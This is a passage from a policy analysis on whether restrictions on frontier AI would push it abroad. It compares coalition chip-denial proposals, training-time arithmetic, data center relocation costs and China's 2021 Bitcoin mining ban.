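This view also offers little help to a state. California has no export controls and no equivalent of IEEPA, and a company that moves from San Francisco to Austin isn't exporting anything. A company could therefore make a credible threat to leave California even if it couldn't credibly threaten to leave the country. The state's main leverage would be the company's wish to keep selling to Californians.

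## The view that a coalition can work without every country

Even if AI companies could not leave the United States, developers in other countries could take over their work. Governments could respond by restricting frontier AI in several countries at once. Some researchers think a coalition could do this without recruiting every country, because most countries have few AI chips and no means of making them. They focus on coverage, meaning the share of the relevant chips, firms or countries that a restriction binds, and care much more about covering chips than countries.

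The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team. The team believes that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, possibly for decades, and inspect those above 10²². The ban would be strict even by 2025 standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times as many operations as the limit.

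Two other proposals would let frontier AI continue under common safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export advanced chips to countries that failed to meet international safeguards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that certifies countries. Its members would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Both resemble the "climate club" that Nordhaus designed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) to make countries cut their emissions.

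### Who controls the supply of AI chips

AI chips are made by a chain of companies, and some steps have hardly any alternative suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, mostly with a process that probably only two or three plants can run. These plants print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market.

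A coalition could stop an outsider from making its own state-of-the-art chips by blocking it at any one of these steps, because the outsider would have to replace them all. Belfield argues that this makes chips easier to control than nuclear technology. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so he thinks an agreement would need the active help of only a few countries.

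Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chip-making machines would need approval from both the United States and China. Otherwise a country could join, build chip plants and then quit. Its plants could keep making new chips for many years, whereas any chips it had bought would be useful for only a few.

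Members would also have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility open to inspectors. An outsider could rent chips instead of buying them, as Chinese developers already do abroad. If it rented a member's chips, inspectors would check that it wasn't using them for a banned training run.

Controlling a high percentage of the world's chips may not be enough, because what an outsider can train depends on the number of chips it has. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and the coalition controlled 99% of them, 100,000 would still be outside its control. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to locate existing chips as well as monitor new ones. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

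### When a country would join

A country outside a climate agreement benefits from other countries' emission cuts without paying for any of its own. Nordhaus argues that this keeps voluntary climate coalitions small. In his simplest model, with identical countries, only coalitions of two or three are stable. As a coalition grows, deeper cuts become worthwhile for the group because they benefit more members. But deeper cuts also cost each member more, so each can save more by leaving while the others keep cutting emissions.

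His solution is to penalize countries that stay out. Members of the club would adopt a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton, and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. A country then joins if

penalty for staying out > net cost of complying

where the net cost is what the country pays to comply, minus any benefit it gets from its own compliance. In Nordhaus's model, a 2% tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside. He finds that relatively low tariffs would persuade most countries to join as long as the carbon price is no higher than $50.

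An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for AI. Suppose complying with a coalition's rules would cost a country $6 billion a year. If members stop buying its AI services, it loses $2 billion, so it stays out. If they also stop selling it chips, its other industries lose another $5 billion, which raises the total penalty to $7 billion, so it joins. But if one major chip supplier is also outside the coalition, the country can buy its chips there. The penalty then falls to about $2 billion, and the country stays out.

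The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes both of these penalties. The import ban is meant to stop firms in non-member countries from undercutting members' firms by spending less on safety, which would be a form of substitution. But as a penalty, it has the same weakness that Nordhaus found in tariffs based on the carbon content of imports. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a tariff would give it almost no reason to clean up its power plants. Likewise, a ban on foreign AI services would not penalize a country that doesn't export any.

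Trager and colleagues suggest a broader ban that would cover goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. It could apply to cars or medicines as well as chatbots, so it would give more countries a reason to join. But it would be harder to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with the help of an uncertified model.

Another drawback of denying chips is that a country that refuses to sell them loses the sales, and its chip companies will probably lobby for exceptions. Nordhaus's tariff benefits the countries that impose it, so they have a reason to keep it. In his model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year even as the club's only member. To keep members enforcing the rules, Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with uncertified countries could then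 lose its own certification, so countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

If enforcement held, companies would also have less reason to move to a permissive country and share the gains with it. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. A country that can't import advanced chips has little to offer a frontier developer, even if its taxes are low.

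The certification that Trager and colleagues propose would cover only civilian AI, not AI that a government builds for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They expect the serious risks to arise first in the private sector, where most frontier AI development happens, and think military arms control will take longer. But a government that wanted to avoid the rules could take over a frontier project.

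The MIRI team also plans for countries that can't be persuaded. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, coalition members would start with sanctions, then use cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. The team's precedents are Iran, whose nuclear program other countries have repeatedly sabotaged, and North Korea, which faced crippling sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea is a discouraging example because it got the weapons anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired them without ever joining the treaty.

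A climate club that covers most emissions can provide most of the benefit of one that covers them all. A halt on superintelligence is different if, as the MIRI team believes, a single project anywhere could kill everyone. The penalties then have to deter every country able to build it.

### How long an outsider would take

Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the size at which the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision. In practice, chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The time needed is then

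time = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

The training run takes about 145 days with 100,000 chips, about four years with 10,000, and about 40 years with 1,000. An outsider with 10,000 chips could attempt the run, but the coalition would have about four years to discover it and intervene. This is the best argument for denying chips, because the coalition only has to keep enough of them from outsiders to make training very slow.

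The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume that developers would use less precise arithmetic and run their chips at half their peak speed, which gives about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 19 months instead of four years. Chips newer than the H100 would need even less time.

The size of the run matters even more. Belfield would allow members to keep training larger models under safety rules, as would Trager and colleagues. If members do so, an outsider has to match runs that keep growing. Belfield thought in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations might be possible by 2030. At the speed in the first estimate, 100,000 H100s would take about 158 years to complete it, so an outsider could hardly compete at the frontier.

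The MIRI draft's goal is harder to achieve because it involves halting members at a fixed level and keeping outsiders there too. Performing 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit, would take less than three days with 10,000 chips and less than ten months with 100. Denying outsiders chips therefore couldn't hold them to the limit that members accept. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, so a small breach might not be a disaster.

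An outsider might not have to train a model from scratch either. Developers have published the weights of many powerful models, and the draft accepts that governments can't stop people from using them. It instead bans further training of these models above 10²³ operations, which 10,000 chips could perform in about seven hours.

### How better algorithms weaken chip denial

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed has fallen about threefold each year. If this continued for two years, the example run would need a ninth as many operations, and an outsider with 10,000 chips could complete it in about five months. The outsider would therefore finish sooner by waiting two years than by starting immediately.

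The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that outsiders' chips would also wear out and become obsolete. This would help the coalition, but probably not enough. If an outsider lost a fifth of its chips each year while its algorithms improved threefold, it could still do 2.4 times as much each year as the year before. The losses would cancel out the improvement only if they reached two-thirds of its chips every year.

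The table shows how long it would be before each stock of chips, if it stayed the same size, could finish the run within six months. The threefold rate of improvement is the historical estimate, and the slower and faster rates are only illustrations.

| Chips outside the coalition | Time for the run with today's algorithms | Wait at 1.5× a year | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 10× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
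| 100,000 | 145 days | None | None | None |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 5.1 years | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 10.8 years | 4.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 396 years | 16.5 years | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |

Removing nine-tenths of the outsiders' chips delays them by only about two years at the historical rate of algorithmic progress, or by one year if algorithms improve tenfold a year. The coalition would also have to find smaller and smaller clusters, which are harder to detect.

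Which rate would apply to outsiders is unclear. The historical estimate comes from a period when the leading companies had huge numbers of chips for experiments and researchers published many of their methods. If coalition members stopped this research, outsiders would have to make discoveries themselves with fewer chips, so progress would probably be slower than threefold a year. This may be why the MIRI team expects that a country with little computing would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

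Progress could also be much faster. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that one invention, the transformer, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If progress were steady, the coalition could at least see that its limits were becoming too loose, but it might not see this after a sudden jump. AI that can do AI research could also speed up progress. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to help substantially in building superintelligence. Models have become much more capable since then, so this is now less reassuring.

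For these reasons the draft restricts research as well as chips. Members would ban research on making general-purpose AI much cheaper to train and on spreading a training run across many small sites. Scher and colleagues concede that without such a ban, a tolerable system of inspections would last only a few years before ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Belfield also accepts that major advances in algorithms or in training across scattered sites would make his proposals much less compelling.

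A coalition that still allows frontier AI can tolerate more algorithmic progress than one that doesn't, because its own developers can use the better algorithms too. It might keep its lead even as outsiders pass successive fixed capability thresholds. A lead would be enough if the main concern is who is ahead, but not if any model above a certain capability level is dangerous regardless of who builds it.

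### Researchers who leave and countries that hesitate

A ban on research is harder to enforce than a ban on selling chips, because researchers can take what they know abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists this talent flight among the main weaknesses of an agreement that leaves some countries out. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. A country outside the agreement could therefore gain a lot by recruiting even a handful of them.

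Their answer is a "do-not-assist" duty. Members would make it illegal for their people and companies to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research anywhere in the world, or to supply chips for it. Someone who moved to a non-member country to continue the work would risk arrest. The duty raises the expected penalty P in the formula for when a firm leaves, and it also applies to individuals. Redwood Research doubted that the United States could stop employees from leaving one at a time, but this duty would at least give them a reason to stay.

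The threat of arrest is limited, though. A researcher who never returns to a member country may be safe, and a non-member's own citizens may never need to visit a member country. The MIRI team therefore proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make it more expensive for outsiders to hire them. The International Science and Technology Center, which began in 1994, set a precedent by finding peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear researchers. Members would also monitor where researchers with sensitive knowledge live and work, which is a lot to ask of people who have done nothing illegal.

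A member government might also cheat by secretly moving its research to a country that inspectors can't enter. The MIRI team worries that even the suspicion of this would destroy trust between members. It proposes whistleblower protections, shared intelligence and inspections at 24 hours' notice. The inspections would help only inside member countries, so the coalition would have to rely on spies and informants elsewhere.

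Some countries may be reluctant to join because monitoring outsiders is expensive, especially at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the cost. Small countries would find this hardest. Their AI firms would also lobby against joining if foreign competitors didn't have to follow the rules. The MIRI team thinks such reluctance could spread from one country to another.

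Under the draft treaty, the members of the executive council, initially the United States and China, would pay for the regular budget. The MIRI team also wants to offer new members technical help and access to the coalition's computing for beneficial uses. These benefits would give countries a reason to join. Trager and colleagues likewise suggest that a small group could start and expand later. They think this might make a broad agreement easier to reach, because countries would know that the group could go ahead without them.

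### Whether the coalition needs China

A coalition can do without most countries, but Scher and colleagues think a halt needs both the United States and China, the two that are hardest to bring together. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

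Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty. But they argue that attitudes could change if leaders came to believe there was even a 10% chance of human extinction, and that the two countries could begin with smaller steps such as sharing information. The treaty wouldn't require the countries to trust each other, because each could check the other's compliance through inspections and its own intelligence agencies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their arms control treaties.

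It's less clear what would happen if one of them later withdrew. The draft gives a withdrawing country 12 months to help neutralize its large chip clusters, and lets the others act against it if it then races for superintelligence. Sanctions and sabotage might stop a small country with 10,000 chips, but using them against a nuclear power with millions would be far more dangerous and much less likely to succeed.

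Belfield thinks a coalition of American allies without China is more likely. The allies already control the supply chain, and many cooperate on export controls against China. He acknowledges that this could increase tension with China, though the agreement he proposes would let China regain access to chips if it met the safeguards. He also expects resentment from large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and accepts that denying chips encourages smuggling, more efficient algorithms and independent supply chains.

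China has already responded in some of these ways. According to figures in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, its AI systems had nearly caught up with American ones despite the chip controls. The controls may have slowed China, but its progress suggests that denying chips wouldn't be enough to contain a country with many skilled researchers, a large existing stock of chips and its own chip industry. In 2024 Belfield thought that China was years if not decades away from making state-of-the-art chips independently, and in 2025 the MIRI team still described its progress as slow. If they are right, a coalition without China could slow Chinese developers for some time but would have few ways to make them stop.

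## What would have to move: mining farms, data centers and AI training clusters compared

Those who expect displacement, those who think American companies can't leave and those who favor a coalition disagree about five questions.

- How much of a restricted activity moves? Ken Griffin talks as if all of it would, while studies of carbon prices have mostly found small effects.
- What has to move with it? A Bitcoin miner needs machines and cheap power. Redwood Research thinks a frontier AI company would also need its employees, money and intellectual property.
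- Is the host country beyond the restricting government's reach? A data center in Malaysia full of American chips may not be.
- Do threats to leave predict departures? Companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate.
- How much coverage is enough? In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*, the United States owned about 75% of the computing power and China 15%, so an agreement between the two would leave out only about a tenth.

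What has to move is the easiest of these to investigate, because it depends mostly on engineering and prices.

### Three kinds of site

A Bitcoin mining machine makes guesses independently of the machines around it. Bitmain's Antminer S19, a common model when China banned mining in 2021, weighs about 15 kg and draws a little over 3 kW. It needs only electricity, moving air and a slow internet connection, so an operator can run thousands of them in one shed or split them between ten sheds in different countries.

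An ordinary cloud data center runs websites, databases and office software for many customers. Most of this work consists of small, separate jobs. According to the investment firm Activant Capital (2026), these jobs need little high-speed networking, so operators connect the servers with low-cost ethernet.

The chips in a training cluster work on one computation and have to exchange results constantly, so engineers pack them close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an Nvidia rack a little over two meters tall that holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a common rack in an ordinary data center. Fans can't remove that much heat, so liquid has to flow through metal plates mounted on the chips. A company moving its cluster abroad couldn't simply rent an empty cloud data center, because the building would probably lack the cooling.

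The table compares the three. The mining figures are rough and based on the S19. Most of the figures for training clusters come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits.

| | Bitcoin mining farm | Ordinary cloud data center | Frontier training cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of hardware | About $1–3 million per MW | Varies widely | About $30 million per MW |
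| Weight of hardware | 15 kg per machine | One or two people can lift a server | Over a tonne per full rack |
| Power per site | Under 1 MW to several hundred | Usually tens of MW | Hundreds of MW to over 1,000 |
| Fast links between machines | Not needed | Modest | Essential |
| Distance to users | Irrelevant | Matters for some services | Irrelevant |
| Construction time | Months | 18–24 months for the shell | 1 to 3.6 years to reach 1,000 MW |
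| Staff | A few technicians | Technicians and security guards | Similar on site, plus researchers who can work elsewhere |
| Main suppliers | Bitmain and a few rivals | Several chip designers | Nvidia for most chips |

Mining is more mobile than AI computing because it can restart almost anywhere that has spare electricity. Freight costs don't explain the difference, since they are a smaller part of the value of AI hardware. A rack of AI chips is worth roughly $2,500 per kilogram, several times as much as a mining machine.

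Dependence on one supplier also makes a training cluster harder to replace. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the Tennessee site that trains Grok. A company that lost access to Nvidia's chips might fall far behind even if it found a host with plenty of land and power.

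### What a gigawatt costs

Cost estimates per gigawatt differ partly because some use server power and others use total facility power, which includes cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Per gigawatt of total facility power, the cost is closer to $30 billion.

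The brokerage Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia puts it at $50–60 billion. Nvidia's figure may be higher because it assumes more expensive future chips. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a cost of up to $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

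Construction times vary even more. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked, the quickest planned to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt in 12 months and the slowest in 3.6 years. Getting electricity can take longer than building. The average wait for power in the United States is four years, according to an industry estimate in Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*

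### Moving 100,000 chips

Suppose an American company has 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one data center and wants to move them abroad. The chips fill about 1,390 racks, at 72 to a rack, and draw roughly 196 MW, not counting cooling. That is no longer an especially large cluster. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment in November 2026.

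At Epoch AI's typical prices, the company's hardware would have cost about $5.9 billion and the rest of the data center about $2.7 billion. Bernstein's figures for the previous generation of racks give a similar total, $8.2 billion, but with a smaller share going to hardware.

Freight would cost little compared with the hardware. If each rack weighs 1.4 tonnes, the whole cluster weighs about 1,900 tonnes. Even at $10 a kilogram by air, the company would pay about $20 million, or 0.3% of what the hardware cost.

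Idle time is much more expensive. In Epoch AI's cost model, which spreads the price of servers and the cost of financing them over their working life, the annual cost is 24% of the price. For this cluster, that is about $1.4 billion a year, or $118 million for every month the chips are idle.

How long the chips would sit idle depends on whether a building is ready for them. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing a data center's roof and starting operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. A company could do some of that before its racks arrived, but it would also have to dismantle the old cluster and get it through customs, so five months is a reasonable guess. If the government ordered the company to stop immediately and construction abroad hadn't begun, building the shell would add 18 months.

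The third column shows diversion, with the old cluster still running at home.

| Extra cost, in $ million | Ship the chips to a finished building | Ship the chips and wait for a building | Place the next cluster abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freight | 20 | 20 | About 0 |
| Idle chips | 580 | 2,700 | 0 |
| Second building | 2,740 | 2,740 | 0 |
| Total | 3,340 | 5,460 | About 0 |

The next cluster would cost about $8.6 billion whether the company built it at home or abroad, so only differences in taxes, wages and power prices count as a cost of diversion. In the earlier formula, the cost of moving (M) is over $3 billion for the existing cluster and close to zero for the next one. If lost markets and penalties are zero, a company facing a rule that costs it $500 million per site would build the next cluster abroad and leave the existing one where it is.

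These totals depend on how much the company can sell its old building for and how long its chips stay useful. If it could sell the building for what it cost, shipping the chips to a finished building would cost only about $600 million. Such a sale is unlikely if the restriction applies to every AI company that might buy the building. If the chips stay useful for only three years, each idle month costs considerably more.

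A company facing the two-year wait would probably not ship its chips. It would lose almost half their purchase price before restarting, and better chips would be on sale by then. It might do better to sell the old chips and buy new ones for the foreign site, if export rules allowed it.

Renting chips abroad avoids the wait, but only on a small scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time for renting at roughly zero for companies investing less than $30 million in computing. At the annual cost in Epoch AI's model, $30 million would pay for the example cluster for about a week.

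### Who has the power to host it

Many countries could host a single 196 MW cluster, but few could host the whole American AI industry. Epoch AI expected AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts of power by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation capacity and 2.5% of China's, but about 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

Other countries can build new power plants, and some want to. Egan (2025) warns in *Global Compute and National Security* that non-democratic countries with capital, available energy and flexible regulation want frontier-scale data centers. Such a country could attract a company by connecting its data center to the grid two years sooner, even if the company's home country had no restrictions. A new cluster in the Gulf is therefore weak evidence that restrictions at home drove a company there.

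Splitting the work between several hosts would make it easier to find enough power. Miners lose almost nothing by doing this. An AI developer can train one model across several sites, but the network between them adds ways for the run to fail. Epoch AI's best guess was that most developers would keep training in single data centers for the next two years, though it wasn't confident.

### Distance to users

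Training can take place far from users because they don't interact with a model until it is finished. The developer sends training data in, waits for weeks or months, and copies the weights out.

Inference is often thought to be different, since someone is waiting for the answer. For chatbots, the distance hardly matters. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, so in Epoch AI's example an answer takes

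10,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.05 seconds

to get from Texas to Tokyo. A model that writes 100 words a second needs 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, or 200 times as long.

Some inference has to run close to its users. A self-driving car can't wait for a braking command from a distant data center, and a video game that an AI generates as it is played would feel slow if the computer were far away. Delays also add up when a model works in many small steps. An AI agent that sends 200 requests from Texas to a computer in Tokyo, one after another, spends about 20 seconds waiting for signals to go there and back. That delay would be irritating in a conversation but trivial in a task that takes an hour.

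Legal requirements can matter more than network delay in determining where a data center has to be. Hospitals, banks and governments often have to keep their data in the country, or choose to, so a provider that serves them needs local data centers. But most chatbot inference could move about as easily as training if a government restricted the data centers that run it.

### Whether researchers follow

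A researcher in San Francisco can start a training run in Norway, so the chips can move without the people. If a government restricts the research itself, the researchers would have to move to continue it. The best-measured precedent is American research on human embryonic stem cells.

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to stem cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

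In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern measured the policy's effect by counting citations. They took 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy and treated each later paper that cited them as follow-on research. They compared these with papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was also a recent American breakthrough but faced no such limits. If the American share of follow-on work fell for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

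American stem cell research was an estimated 35–40% below the expected level after the policy. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002–03 and 29% in 2004–07. By 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

Scientists with money or foreign contacts coped best. Output fell by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions, and the top universities recovered almost completely. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but was not affected after that, while the number written by Americans alone fell much more.

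The study measures where papers came from, so it can't show how many scientists emigrated. It can't provide a leakage rate either, because it measures American output only relative to foreign output. If each would have been 100 papers without the policy, a 40% relative decline could mean 60 American papers and 100 foreign ones, with no leakage. It could also mean 75 American papers and 125 foreign ones, with the increase abroad fully offsetting the American loss.

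The cause is also not entirely clear. American output was already down by about half in 2001, although the policy came only in August and papers take months to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had discouraged researchers. Some researchers also seem to have switched fields instead of countries. When the study used research on animal and adult stem cells as the comparison, most of the effect disappeared, probably because laboratories could easily switch between kinds of cell.

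The closest AI parallel to the stem cell case is a limit on public funding, which would hardly affect companies that raise billions privately. A ban would also rule out private money, the kind that kept Harvard's stem cell research going. It might rule out collaboration too, if it included something like the MIRI team's "do-not-assist" duty. The stem cell case suggests that researchers look for ways to continue at home before they consider emigrating, but it doesn't show what they do when they can't.

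Knowledge can also spread without anyone emigrating. Egan notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, and that R1 performed about as well. Many people believe that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI, either by training on o1's answers or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

### Data centers at sea and in orbit

A company that built on a ship or a satellite to avoid having a host country would still be subject to the law. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty over the waters within 12 nautical miles of its coast and can regulate commercial platforms out to 200 nautical miles. Beyond that, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. A company could choose the flag of a lenient country, but its home government could still punish its executives, and the ship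 would need fuel, spare parts and a data connection from somewhere.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the state that registers it. It also requires governments to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space, so an American company wouldn't escape American regulation by launching its chips. The engineering would also be difficult. The 196 MW cluster would need about half a square kilometer of solar panels, assuming they convert 30% of sunlight into electricity, plus equipment to get rid of its heat.

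Redwood Research points out that a company with data centers in space would still depend on the same chip supply chain. The US government could therefore cut off its supply of replacement chips without reaching the satellites.

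## Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban

In 2021 the Chinese government closed down the world's largest Bitcoin mining industry. The ban is unusually good evidence about displacement because anyone can estimate the network's total computing power from its public records, and researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance were already tracking which countries that power was in.

Miners compete to guess a number. Whoever guesses it first adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger and earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses miners make per second. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) reports that in May 2021 about 2.9 million machines made 160 quintillion guesses per second, or 160 exahashes per second (EH/s).

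Bitcoin mining machines are easy to move because they work independently, and Chinese miners already moved theirs every year to follow cheap electricity. In the 2020 rainy season, cheap hydropower raised Sichuan's share of Chinese mining from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6% (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*).

Miners also gain when other miners stop. Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. The network therefore pays out about the same number of new bitcoins however many machines are running. If 38% of the hashrate disappears, each remaining machine soon earns

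1 ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 1.61

times as many new bitcoins as before. A ban in one country therefore gives miners everywhere else a reason to buy more machines and keep old ones running. The result would be substitution, even if no Chinese machine ever crossed the border.

### Four months of orders

Inner Mongolia banned mining in the spring of 2021. The national government followed on May 21, when a financial stability committee under Vice-Premier Liu He called for efforts to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin", according to the State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021). Earlier national efforts had achieved little, partly because some remote areas wanted the revenue. This time Inner Mongolia said it would discipline officials who helped miners, Bloomberg reported in *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021).

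Xinjiang's government told power plants in one industrial zone to close the bitcoin mines there by June 9. Miners in the region with a combined capacity of 1.9 GW reportedly shut down, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown* (2021).

On June 18, Sichuan told local governments and electricity companies to find and shut down 26 suspected mining projects by June 20, according to a translation by CoinDesk. Many in the industry had expected more leniency there because the province relies largely on hydropower, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021). A former miner told the news agency AFP that officials came to check that miners had stopped work and removed their machines (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021).

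Industry analysts estimated that more than 70% of Chinese mining capacity went offline in one week in June, according to Fortune (2021). The Global Times, a state tabloid, put the total closed at over 90%.

The nationwide rule came after the provinces had already closed most of the large mines. On September 24, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, published a notice that banned new mining projects and forbade power companies to supply miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Existing mines were supposed to wind down in an orderly way and pay a surcharge on their electricity in the meantime. Chinese courts have since refused to enforce mining contracts. In one case, a Beijing court dismissed a claim for 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income.

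### What Beijing wanted

The May committee presented the crackdown as a way to control financial risk. The September notice instead emphasized saving energy and cutting carbon emissions, and said mining contributed little to the economy.

Coal was also a concern. A participant in high-level government meetings told Bloomberg that demand from Bitcoin miners had led some coal producers to reopen idle pits without permission, which contributed to a rise in fatal accidents. An accident at one such pit in Xinjiang had trapped 21 people in April. But coal can't have been the only reason for the ban, since Sichuan closed Bitcoin mines that ran mostly on hydropower (Shen and John, 2021, for Reuters).

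China could achieve nearly all of these aims without reducing mining anywhere else. Its investors would be less exposed to Bitcoin, its coal mines would face less demand, and its emissions would fall. Limiting climate change is the exception, because it depends on the world's total emissions.

### The fall and the recovery

China's share of Bitcoin mining had been falling long before the ban. The table shows Cambridge's estimates for the three countries that mattered most. The August figures come from *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) and the January figures from *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

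| Share of world hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.11% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.84% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.22% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining fell by 75.5 percentage points between September 2019 and August 2021, but 29.5 of those points came before May 2021, so attributing the whole fall to the ban would overstate its effect. Some of the earlier decline may also be due to a change in the sample. Foundry USA, one of the companies that supply Cambridge's data, wasn't in the sample in 2019 but had joined by February 2021. It probably has more American customers than the others, so adding it would have made China's share look smaller.

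A falling share doesn't have to mean less mining. If a country's hashrate stays the same while the world's doubles, its share halves.

The world's hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021 and reached a low of 57.47 EH/s on June 27. It was back near its earlier level by December 21, at 193.64 EH/s, and set a record of 248.11 EH/s in February 2022. Daily figures are noisy because researchers infer them from how quickly miners happen to find blocks, but they clearly show that mining recovered in about six months.

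### How Cambridge locates miners

Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and shares the rewards so that each miner has a steadier income. Miners who connect to a pool reveal an internet address, which usually indicates their country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collects country totals from a few pools and assumes that the rest of the network has the same distribution. Its sample covers only 32–38% of the world's hashrate and comes mainly from pools that used to have their headquarters in China, according to its *Methodology*.

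Miners can disguise their location by routing their connection through another country. In August 2021, Ireland appeared to have 4.68% of the world's mining and Germany 4.48%, but there was little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country. Rauchs thought miners elsewhere were probably using Irish and German IP addresses.

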